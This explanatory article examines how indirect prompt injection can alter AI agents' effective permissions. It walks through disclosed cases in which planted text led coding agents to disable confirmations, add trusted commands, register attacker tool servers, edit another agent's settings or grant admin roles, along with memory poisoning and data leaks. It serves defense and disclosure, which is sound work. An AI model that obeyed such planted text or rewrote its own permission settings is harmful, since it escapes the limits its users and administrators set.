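# Why an AI agent's effective permissions change at runtime under prompt injection, and how they can be checked continuously

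## Agent permissions and indirect prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, opening web pages, sending e-mail or running commands. It chooses these steps itself to complete a task that a user has set. Because a wrong step can do damage, the people who deploy an agent set its permissions: which folders it may write to, which accounts it may use and which steps need a person's approval. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

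Often an indirect prompt injection makes an agent do something harmful that its permissions already allowed. But permissions are stored as data in settings files, access grants and lists of connected tools, and an agent that can edit files or press an approval button can sometimes change them. Injected text can then lead the agent to rewrite the limits on its next step, so the list of permissions that an administrator made beforehand no longer describes what the agent can do.

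### The agent loop

The software around the model, called the harness, runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final answer, which ends the loop.

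Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, so a web page that the agent fetched at step three is still in the model's input at step forty, unless the harness has replaced the conversation with a summary to save space.

The model can act on files and networks only by emitting text that describes a call, which the harness then executes or rejects. Any limit that holds regardless of the model's output must therefore be enforced by the harness, the operating system or the remote service. Codex also describes the limits to the model in its opening prompt, which includes a message about the sandbox (the restricted environment in which commands run), the folders open to writing and when to ask the user, but this message doesn't enforce them. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard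 for connecting outside tools to agents, have to enforce their own guardrails.

These limits can also change in ordinary use, so an agent can end a session with different permissions from those it started with, even without an attacker. Bolin notes that the sandbox configuration and the approval mode can change in the middle of a conversation. An MCP server can also change the list of tools it offers while the agent is running.

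### Why planted text works

SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases. An attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for a name or an address, and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that nothing in the data can run as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a fix like this can't be applied to language models. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and it processes the instructions and data in that text in the same way.

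Developers mark the parts of that stream with tags that give each passage's role (system, user, tool output and so on), and training teaches the model to give some roles more weight than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model internally represents each passage's role according to its tag. They trained simple classifiers to recognize the tag from the model's internal activations, using identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could not rely on wording. When they then put a short conversation about gardening entirely inside user tags, style overrode the tags. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning and only 2% of being user text.

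The effect also appears in agents' behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but they have stronger causal evidence for a related attack, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. When they rephrased the text to remove the imitation but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

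Not every planted instruction works. In one of their tests, a plain fake command in a web page succeeded 26% of the time against one model and at most 2% of the time against each of the others. Training lowers the success rate, but it has not produced a boundary like a database's, which holds regardless of what the text says.

A harmless example from David C shows how indirect prompt injection works. A recruiter's system uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and pass them on to interview. The candidate has no account on the system and has not broken into anything, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction when it reads the CV.

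The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues pointed out that the attacker need not be the person typing, and called this variant indirect prompt injection. One of their demonstrations used the Bing chat sidebar of the time, which could read whatever page was open in the browser. Text on that page that a human reader could not see was enough to steer the model. The demonstrations are now dated, but the general claim has held up better. They argued that once a model retrieves text for itself, processing that text resembles running a stranger's program. They also foresaw assistants that would read an email containing instructions, collect personal data and email it out, at a time when such assistants were barely on the market.

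### What an agent may do, on record and in fact

According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code can read files without approval but needs approval to run shell commands or edit files. A user can answer an approval request with "yes, don't ask again". For file edits, that approval lasts until the session ends, while for a shell command it is permanent but covers only that command in that project directory. Agents accumulate these *standing grants*, which are approvals that remain in effect after the action they were given for.

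The permission rules are lines in a file. Anthropic's sample allows the agent to run the project's test script without asking, but blocks it from using curl, a program that fetches and sends data over the network, and from accessing a folder of secrets. The project's connections to outside tools are in another file.

An agent's *configured permissions* are what such settings, its roles and its credentials allow on record. Its *effective permissions* are the actions that would go through if the agent proposed them now. Effective permissions can be narrower or broader than configured ones. An expired password leaves an entry on record that no longer works, and a rule against curl does little if another allowed program can reach the network. The *permission state* is all the stored facts that decide the effective permissions: settings files, allow-rules, access grants, saved approvals and connected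 tools. A *permission snapshot* is a record of an agent's permissions at one moment, such as during an audit or on the day of deployment.

Miller and Shapiro's 2003 paper on access control, *Paradigm Regained*, distinguishes a system's "protection state", the arrangement of permissions at an instant, from its "update rules", which govern who may alter permissions. An audit that records the protection state but not the update rules omits what determines how long its findings will stay true.

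### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were also in that directory. The compiler let any user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

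Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, the staff and the user who had started it. When it opened a file, it had no way to state which authority it was using. The term *confused deputy* has come to mean a program that one party can lead into misusing authority it holds from another. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. A user who wants the compiler to write somewhere must then give it a right to write there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave a first formal definition of a program free of the problem and related it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input should not determine what trusted code does.

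In Hardy's account, the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added the license. Nobody could have found the fault by looking at only the program or only the license.

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, built a test in which a support engineer asks a browser agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. A note on the page claims that the work is blocked until someone clears an access review. The agent follows the link, presses "Approve access" for a third party's program, and tells the engineer that the work is no longer blocked. It uses the authority of the user's signed-in session on a target supplied by the page. In a second scenario, the page supplied an address that would receive the account's billing events. Across both scenarios and two commercial models, the unauthorized action succeeded in all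 73 attack runs without a defense. It happened in none of 92 runs with a harmless note instead of the planted one. The setting somewhat favored the attacker because the consent page had only one button and the service never required the password again.

Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no repair to the model will reliably keep one party's wishes apart from another's.

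### Permission and authority

Mark Miller's work on capabilities distinguishes a program's permission from its authority. As he and Shapiro define the terms, *permission* covers what a program may do directly to the objects it can reach, and *authority* covers the effects it can cause, either directly or through other programs that act on its requests. For example, only a web server and its administrator have permission to read the file behind a home page, but any visitor has authority to see the text, because the server will send it on request. Miller developed the terms in his dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006). *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) defines them formally, with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it may eventually be able to do.

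How much authority a program needs depends on how its user gives it a task. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp` receives two file names, and because the user might name any file, it has to run with access to everything the user can open. The command `cat`, with its input and output redirected, receives two files that the shell has already opened, and it could do the job with access to nothing else. Most agents are like `cp`. They get a task in words and a session or shell with all of the user's access, because nobody knows beforehand which objects the task will involve.

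Even specialists disagree about what "permission" means. In *Permity*, an August 2026 mailing-list thread on capabilities, David Nicol proposed that it means what a policy allows, while Alan Karp insisted that it means what a program can invoke. Readers of papers on agents are likely to find both senses.

### A coding agent that can edit its own settings

Take an invented coding agent, which resembles a real vulnerability. It may read and write any file in the project folder without asking. It must ask before it runs a command or uses the network. The settings that contain these rules are themselves a file in the project folder. Written as the set of actions that go through without a question, its effective permissions at the start are

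E0 = {read, write}.

Now the agent opens a file of project notes. A stranger has added a paragraph which explains that the tests fail unless the settings file includes two further lines, and gives the lines. They allow commands and network access. The agent edits the file. This is a write inside the project folder, which E0 contains, so the harness asks no question. When the harness next reads its settings, the effective permissions are

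E1 = {read, write, command, network}.

The agent was allowed to do everything it did. If the harness read its settings only at startup, the change would not take effect until the next session. That is hardly better, because the user would then have less reason to connect it with the notes. The same edit could also happen without the planted paragraph, if a careless user asked for it or the model made it while trying to be helpful. With injection, an attacker is deliberately trying to cause the edit.

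The example shows that *permissions are static only if no permitted action can alter the permission state.* If no action in E0 can change that state, E0 is still the available set after each action, so no sequence of actions gives the agent an action outside E0. If even one permitted action can change the state, a snapshot of E0 holds only until the agent takes that action.

Read strictly, the condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because an edit that duplicates an existing rule changes the file but not the effective permissions. But an agent that can add a redundant rule can generally add a useful one. The condition also covers only the agent's actions, while a snapshot can also become outdated when a user grants an approval or a tool server offers a new tool. Finally, "can alter" has to include indirect ways. An agent that may not write to the settings file may still be allowed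 to write a script that another program later runs with wider access, and that script can make the edit. The check therefore has to cover the agent's authority over the permission state, in Miller's sense, and not just its direct permissions.

Miller's terms also allow a different reading of the same events. The agent's permissions grew, but its authority did not, because it could reach commands and the network from the beginning, in two steps instead of one. Someone who had worked out its authority on the first day would have listed all four actions. Miller and Shapiro describe this kind of forecast. From the current arrangement and the update rules, one may be able to calculate a conservative bound on future permissions, which gives either a dependable "no" or a "maybe". Formal results older than either paper address how far such calculations can go in general. For the coding agent, the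 answer on "command" would have been "maybe", which would have been a sufficient warning.

By contrast, prompt injection can make an e-mail assistant leak data without changing its effective permissions. Suppose the assistant can only read the user's mail and send mail in the user's name. A message arrives with instructions to find the latest invoice and forward it to an outside address, and the assistant complies. Its effective permissions are {read mail, send mail} both before and after the message arrives, so the condition for static permissions holds and the snapshot is accurate. The attacker's text influenced only which permitted actions the assistant took and which address it used.

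### Three things called a change in permissions

Writers on agent security use "the agent's permissions changed" for at least three different events.

The clearest kind of change is a change of record, which alters the permission state, for example by adding an allow-rule, a tool connection or an access grant. The coding agent is one example, and the approval in the browser test is another. Hossen calls an action "authorization-bearing" when it changes who holds access to the user's resources. The grant that his agent approved gave access to a third party's program, so it changed the record at the service but not the agent's own permissions. The grant remained in force after the agent's session had ended.

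An agent's reach can change while its recorded permissions stay the same. This happens when a program the agent is already allowed to run starts doing something different. Karp writes in the *Permity* thread that your authority changes when the object you invoke changes its behavior, although your permission is the same. This is easy to arrange with coding agents. Anthropic's sample settings file lets the agent run the project's test script without asking, and the script's behavior depends on files in the project. An agent allowed to edit those files can make the script do almost anything that the surrounding sandbox does not block, and an auditor comparing the permission rules before and after would find no difference.

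In a change of choice, only the agent's selection of actions shifts, while the record and the reach stay the same, as with the e-mail assistant. Greshake and colleagues noted that an attacker may make such a shift persist by getting the planted text copied into an assistant's memory, where it continues to influence later sessions. This still makes no new action possible.

Writers disagree about whether a change in what an agent chooses to do counts as a change in its permissions. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of about 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as an "authorization bypass", in which content from a tool, which has no authority of its own, is acted on with the user's authority. They define authorization as applying to one action, for one person and one task, so an agent can hold a valid credential and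 still lack authorization for the request it is making. On that definition, forwarding the invoice was never permitted. Greshake and colleagues lean toward the same view when they classify the misuse of an assistant's connections as privilege escalation.

By contrast, Miller called the confused deputy, in the same thread, one of many excess-authority bugs, in which a participant has more authority than anyone intended. If the excess authority is the bug, it existed before the attacker's message arrived, and the attacker only used the message to exploit it.

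There is some reason to prefer the narrower usage, because the three events have to be detected in different ways. Comparing a new snapshot with an old one shows whether the record has changed. Detecting a change in reach also requires knowing what the invoked programs now do. No snapshot can show that a stranger chose the address on an e-mail, so detecting that requires comparing the message with what the user asked for. If all three are called a change in permissions, people can easily buy a remedy for one and expect it to cover the others.

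## Documented cases in which content changed an agent's permissions

Since mid-2025, security researchers have repeatedly used planted text to make commercial agents rewrite their own settings, connect new tool servers, edit another agent's settings or give tasks to a more privileged agent. Nearly all of this evidence comes from demonstrations in which researchers attacked their own machines and test accounts, usually telling the agent's maker before publishing. The exceptions are attempts by strangers to inject text into an agent on one of Google's code repositories, and a marketing practice that targets the memory of chat assistants.

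### An agent's own settings

The hypothetical coding agent in the previous section closely resembles GitHub Copilot as it was in June 2025. Copilot's agent mode, which runs inside Microsoft's code editor VS Code, could also edit the settings file in the project folder without approval, and it saved its edits to disk immediately. A single line in that file turned off the confirmations that terminal commands and web access otherwise needed. The setting was experimental, but ordinary installations of VS Code supported it.

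In *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how he exploited this combination. He put instructions in a source code file and then asked Copilot about the file. Copilot added the line to its settings and applied it immediately. The confirmations stopped, and in the same session the agent ran a command that opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware. In a further test, he had the agent download a program that put the machine under remote control.

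Rehberger reported the fault on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue and released a fix in its August security update. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and a third researcher, Ari Marzuk, seems to have found it in parallel, so it probably wasn't very hard to find. GCVE's public catalogue entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives the fault, CVE-2025-53773, a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, but it made that assessment on 13 August 2025, a day after the entry appeared, so it doesn't cover any later attacks on people who had not updated.

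Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, had a similar fault, but it kept its list of commands that could run without approval outside the project, in the user's private configuration folder. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* points out that this is typically the better place, because most agents can write only inside the project. Amp, however, could also write outside the project without asking. Planted text could therefore make Amp add commands to the list or register a new tool server, which Amp launched immediately. Rehberger found the fault in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within a few days.

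He tested Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), on the day of its release, 15 July 2025. Kiro could also write files without approval, including the file that listed its trusted commands and the one that listed its tool servers. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes an attack in which a comment in a source file leads the agent to put every shell command on the trusted list and then run one. AWS fixed this in version 0.1.42, released on 1 August, and issued no CVE number.

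AWS acknowledged in its security bulletin of 7 October 2025, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*, that Kiro had made these changes without confirmation in both Autopilot and Supervised modes. The new version required confirmation only in Supervised mode. AWS also said the attacker needs "local system access" to plant the instructions, while Rehberger held that a remote attacker who controls any data Kiro processes could carry out the attack. A second finding on Kiro, half a year later, supported Rehberger's view.

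### Newly connected tool servers

The file that lists an agent's tool servers is an especially valuable target. Each entry contains the command that starts the server, so anyone who can add an entry can run a program with the user's privileges. That program can do damage even if the user never calls the new tool.

Cursor, another code editor with a built-in agent, had this weakness in July 2025. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes an attack that began with a message in a public Slack channel. The developer had connected Cursor to Slack, so the agent could read the message, which led it to propose a change to the tool-server file. Cursor wrote proposed edits to disk before the developer accepted them and immediately started any new server in the file, so the attacker's program ran before the developer could click "reject". The agent had started with access to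 the servers the developer had chosen, and the attack let an outsider run any program under the developer's account.

Abu's team, Aim Labs, reported the fault on 7 July, and Cursor merged a fix the next day. The public record, GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), describes the cause differently. According to this record, which refers to Cursor's own advisory, editing an existing settings file of this type required approval but creating a new one did not, so the attack worked wherever the file did not yet exist. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the first fault is repaired by requiring approval earlier, and the second by requiring it for new files as well as edits. The corrected version is 1.3 in Abu's account and 1.3.9 in the public record. On the day of publication, CISA again noted no exploitation.

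According to Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, an attacker must combine the file fault with a separate prompt injection. Prompt injection is not always necessary, however. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* reports that Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, automatically loaded tool servers from a project's files, so a developer could lose cloud credentials just by opening a malicious project. A defense that only looks for injected instructions would not have stopped this attack. AWS has fixed the fault (CVE-2026-12957).

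*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes another case involving Kiro's tool-server file, from joint research by the security companies Intezer and Kodem Security. A developer asked Kiro to fetch a page that looked like ordinary documentation but contained invisible text. Kiro asked for permission to fetch the page, and the developer agreed. Kiro then added an entry to the tool-server file in the developer's home directory without asking, reloaded the file and started the server. A warning about the configuration change sometimes appeared, but Kiro reloaded the file whatever the developer answered.

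The attack succeeded within one or two attempts. However, the developer's request told Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions", which made the attacker's task easier than a plain request for a summary would have. The program in the test sent only the machine's name, the user's name and the operating system to the researchers' own server. One of the test setups used Autopilot mode, which Fishbein describes as the default for trusted projects and which the 2025 fix did not cover, according to AWS's bulletin.

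The researchers reported the fault on 11 February 2026. AWS told them on 3 April that it had deployed a fix, which they confirmed in version 0.11.130. Amazon decided not to issue a CVE for their finding, but on 2 June it published AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), about other files that Kiro's writing tool could reach before version 0.11, including one whose contents can run automatically when someone opens a folder. In less than a year, Kiro needed fixes for a list of trusted commands, for tool-server settings and for files that start programs. Because a coding agent has to write files to be useful, its maker has to know in advance which files are dangerous.

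### Another agent's settings

By September 2025, several makers had stopped their agents from changing their own settings without permission. Commenting on a new experiment by Rehberger, Willison (2025) noted in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that "sensible agents" had this protection, but that it failed as soon as a developer used two different agents on the same project.

In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Rehberger describes a developer who uses both GitHub Copilot and Claude Code on one project. Planted text leads Copilot to write to Claude Code's configuration. Copilot's own permissions stay the same, but when the developer next starts Claude Code, it loads the altered settings and runs the attacker's program. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings. Rehberger reported the attack to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough to fix immediately,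 though he adds that the team might look into better protection.

Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, independently found the same attack as Rehberger in March 2026, using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. By then, each agent generally refused direct requests to weaken its own settings, and Codex's sandbox also made its own configuration folder read-only. But each agent would still rewrite the other's settings. Codex treated Claude Code's configuration as an ordinary project file, which a coding agent is expected to edit.

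The agents refused when one text contained the plan for both of them, but both complied when each saw only the part that concerned the other. The refusals therefore depended on the model recognizing an attack from what it could see. Kaplan notes that an attacker may also talk a model out of such a refusal. He gives no count of attempts, so his post shows that the attack was possible in March 2026, but not how reliably it worked.

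Kaplan compares the attack to an old Windows technique in which an intruder with few rights alters a startup script and waits for an administrator to run it. The planted text takes effect only later, in a program with wider access and in a session whose user may never have seen it.

Both products address this with managed settings, which an administrator stores outside the project and project settings cannot override. Neither product enables them by default, and an organization has to set them up correctly and separately for each agent that may handle untrusted code. Rehberger recommended isolating each agent's configuration from the others and asking the user before any agent writes to hidden configuration files. Asking before such writes would also cover the files of agents installed later.

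### Reach through a more privileged agent

An agent with few permissions can also get an agent with more permissions to act for it, without any change to either agent's settings. Google develops the Python version of its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, in a public GitHub repository. In mid-2026, a triage agent there read new pull requests, which are proposed code changes that outsiders may submit. It could look up, label and comment on them. Another agent carried out instructions that maintainers wrote in comments, and the automation started it only if the commenter had a trusted status such as member or collaborator. However, the triage agent posted its comments from a user account that had collaborator status.

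Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, worded a pull request so that the triage agent's comment became an instruction to the maintainers' agent. The automation checked the account that posted the comment, found that it belonged to a collaborator, and started the second agent. That agent could run shell commands because its settings, which appeared to confine it to a set of GitHub tools, did not restrict its other tools. An outsider who could only propose changes could therefore run commands on the machine behind the automation and take the automation's access token. With the token, the outsider could edit maintainers' comments and submit approving reviews in the automation's name, which together could make a malicious change look as if people had already checked it. A maintainer still had to merge the change.

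The automation failed in the same way as Hardy's compiler. It correctly identified the account that wrote the comment but had no way to tell whose wish the comment expressed.

Lisichkin, of Pillar Security, reported the finding on 2 June 2026. Google hardened the repository but paid no reward, because the attack still required deceiving a maintainer. Over the weekend after his initial discovery, the repository had gained two more automated workflows with the same flaw. The first analyzed issues submitted by the public. Text planted in an issue could make it post the comment that started the second, which wrote code. The second workflow held a long-lived access token and a key to Google's cloud service. A filter was supposed to limit its commands to two ordinary developer programs, but permitted commands could launch other code, and nothing checked the files that the agent wrote.

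He reported this on 5 June. The workflows were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. The company judged the impact smaller than it looked because code passed through a further internal review before reaching the product. Lisichkin concedes that nobody outside Google could tell how much the stolen token would have allowed.

Lisichkin ran the attack on a replica in his company's lab, though the production system also had the flaw. His company presents the finding as the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in production. On the real repository, another researcher had already made the triage agent print a harmless marker, and Lisichkin sent Google a log of injection attempts by other people. This shows that outsiders were probing the first step in public, but not that anyone completed the chain against Google.

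An earlier case comes from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle internal support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can look for other agents to finish a task they cannot complete alone. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells monitoring for such systems, created a user account that could open tickets but not read other people's, and used it to write instructions into a ticket. When an administrator asked a simple agent to categorize the ticket, that agent recruited a more capable one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents could do this because they ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task.

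In other tests, Costello got an agent to assign the administrator role to the attacker's account, which goes further than the copied ticket. Like the access grant in Hossen's browser test, the new role is a recorded change that remains after the agent's task ends.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behavior was intended and clarified its documentation. He agreed in a sense, telling The Hacker News (November 2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". By default, agents that a company deploys in the same place join one team and can find each other. He recommends separating the teams and requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send e-mail. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not an incident.

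### Stored memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions. An agent may treat these notes as trusted instructions even though they don't set its permissions, and they are often stored near files that do. Researchers at Cisco found a way to alter Claude Code's memory so that the change affected every project and session, even after the computer restarted.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a Cisco researcher for the nonprofit, which publishes security guidance, describes an attack that begins when a developer copies a stranger's project and asks an agent for help. The agent notices that some required packages are missing and suggests installing them, and the developer approves. Malicious content then reaches the agent's memory and its global hooks configuration. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, so they are part of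 the agent's permission state in a way that remembered text is not. After the installation, the stranger's project can influence the agent's work on all projects instead of just that one, and the agent gives the developer insecure advice.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code by removing user memories from the system prompt, the opening instructions that the model gives special weight. Cisco reported that this closed the specific path its researchers had used. The change gave remembered text less weight but did not make memory trustworthy, and it is unclear from the OWASP account whether Anthropic also changed how hooks work. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) described the method as disclosed and fixed by April 2026.

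*Bad Memory* (July 2026), a study of prompt injection through persistent memory, found that attack success and the survival of the planted text varied substantially with the system, the model and the attacker's goal. Results for one product therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

There are also records of attempts to plant instructions in the memory of real users' assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that numerous links on the public web open a chat assistant with a prompt already filled in, which tells the assistant to remember a company as a source to recommend. TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions* gives Microsoft's count as more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, whether or not the assistant obeyed. The user has to click the link, so the prompt arrives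 as the user's own message rather than inside a document the assistant reads. A successful attempt changes which products the assistant recommends, possibly for months, but doesn't give it any new actions.

### Leaks that left permissions unchanged

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the most widely known prompt injection of 2025, changed no permissions. It attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search an organization's mail and documents. According to the reconstruction in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outsider sent an e-mail containing instructions. When the assistant later retrieved that e-mail, it also gathered other internal data and encoded it in a web request that the outsider could observe. The victim did not have to click anything.

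Copilot could already search the organization's content and cause outgoing requests before the e-mail arrived, and its abilities were the same afterwards. Aim Labs, the team behind the Cursor finding, discovered the attack and disclosed it in June 2025. Microsoft fixed the service centrally and reported no known exploitation against customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes the attack in its title as the first "real-world" exploit of its type. The affected product was in real use, but no victims are known. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3, higher than the 7.8 for the Copilot fault that switched off every confirmation, so a permission change is not a reliable sign of how serious an attack is.

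ShadowLeak worked in a similar way on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An e-mail contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a URL containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might not have detected it. Researchers reported the vulnerability in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that this case, too, was not evidence of a campaign against real users.

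### What a snapshot would have shown

If an administrator had recorded each system's permissions the day before the attack, the entries for Copilot, Amp, Kiro and Cursor would have listed certain commands as needing confirmation, or only certain tool servers as connected. The planted text would have made those entries false. An administrator who checked Copilot again an hour later would have found the change, but the attacker's command would already have run.

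A more thorough administrator could have predicted the faults in Copilot and Amp, where the settings file was in a folder the agent could write to. Both the file's location and the writable folders were discoverable. Finding the faults in Cursor and the later version of Kiro required testing the software. Cursor's approval rule exempted new files, and Kiro reloaded its configuration whatever the user answered, but these behaviors would not have been in any list of settings.

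In the cross-agent attacks, the snapshot of the agent that read the planted text remained accurate, but the snapshot of the other agent went out of date. An auditor who examined only the first agent would have found nothing wrong before or after the attack. The altered settings stay on disk until the second agent starts, so comparing them with its snapshot at startup could catch the change.

A snapshot of permissions would have revealed the first attack path in Google's repository to anyone who read two entries together: the triage agent had a collaborator's account, and a collaborator's comment could start the maintainers' agent. Developers created the second path when they added the new workflows over a weekend, without any change by an attacker, so a snapshot from the week before would have missed it. ServiceNow's team settings also showed in advance that a weak agent could recruit a strong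 one, but the old list of roles was wrong once an agent had made the attacker an administrator.

For EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the snapshot would have been correct throughout. It would have shown an assistant that reads strangers' e-mail, has access to private data and can send requests externally. An administrator could have recognized the danger of that combination without knowing about the attack. In the Claude Code case, comparing snapshots could have revealed the altered hooks, but the false memories would not have appeared in any list of permissions.

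## The case for fixing the limits in advance

The danger in EchoLeak was visible in the assistant's permissions before anyone wrote the attack. Some security researchers generalize from cases like this, arguing that planted text can change what a model requests, but software outside the model still decides whether the request goes through. Before putting an agent into use, a designer can therefore assume that every injection succeeds, work out the worst that the agent could then do, and remove permissions until that outcome is acceptable.

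### Assuming every injection succeeds

The e-mail assistant from earlier can read and send the user's mail, so an attacker who controls everything the model requests can obtain the whole mailbox and write to anyone as the user. If the mail service lets the assistant write only to the user's colleagues, the attacker can no longer send the mailbox to an outside address, though colleagues may still receive fraudulent requests. If the assistant can save drafts but not send them, the attacker also needs the user to send one. The designer can compare these versions without estimating how easily planted text can manipulate the model.

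OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines three terms for this kind of analysis. An agent's "reachable surface" is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to it. Its "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible once the controls are in force, and its "maximum completed effect" is the most serious thing it can finish before someone or something else must make an independent decision. In the guide's example, an agent summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits the sending, but the agent has still read sensitive records, which could leak by another permitted route.

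The case for fixing an agent's limits in advance is that neither the model nor a filter in front of it can be relied on to recognize every attack. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) objects that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can phrase the same instruction in endlessly many ways and needs only one to work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its design must make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

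Another reason to bound an agent's actions instead of predicting them is that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will do harm. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm means determining whether the harmless program finishes, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve that for all programs. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, prediction becomes possible in principle but remains intractable. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, proves a related theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever produce actions that violate a fixed set of permissions.

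A harness can reject a forbidden call when the model requests it, without having predicted the request. This theorem therefore doesn't show that predefined permissions fail when a harness enforces them, although *SoK* presents it as a failure of such permissions. The results do count against filters that inspect programs, because, as Franco and Gershenson show, no algorithm can separate all programs that behave like a given dangerous one from those that don't. A designer who lets an agent run code should therefore assume that the agent can do anything the sandbox allows, even if the list of approved commands is short.

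### Least privilege and sandboxes

The oldest way to limit the worst case is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, apply this principle to company data. They recommend limiting each query to records the user could already open, before any result reaches the model. Instructing the model to withhold records doesn't count as a limit, because "the model is never the control".

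Limiting an agent to its user's access is only a start. In a case study of a booking assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that this measure stops a malicious user from reading other people's calendars, but an attacker can still misuse another user's access by planting text in a calendar event which that user reads. Since most users can do far more than any single task needs, OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a particular task and resource.

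In a sandbox, the operating system restricts the files, network addresses and other programs that code can reach. OpenAI warns in its guide that a harness does not provide this isolation by itself. For a database agent that writes and runs its own Python code, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a sandbox with only the necessary connections, and judge that this does not make the agent less useful. The sandbox doesn't prevent every leak, because the code can still put confidential data into the charts and answers it is supposed to produce.

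### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Computing a worst case in full takes effort, so some authors offer a shortcut for the most common disaster, data theft. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can get an agent with all three to fetch private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this. Makers who fixed such flaws usually blocked the external communication. Blocking it completely can be difficult, because loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click is enough to transmit data.

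Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

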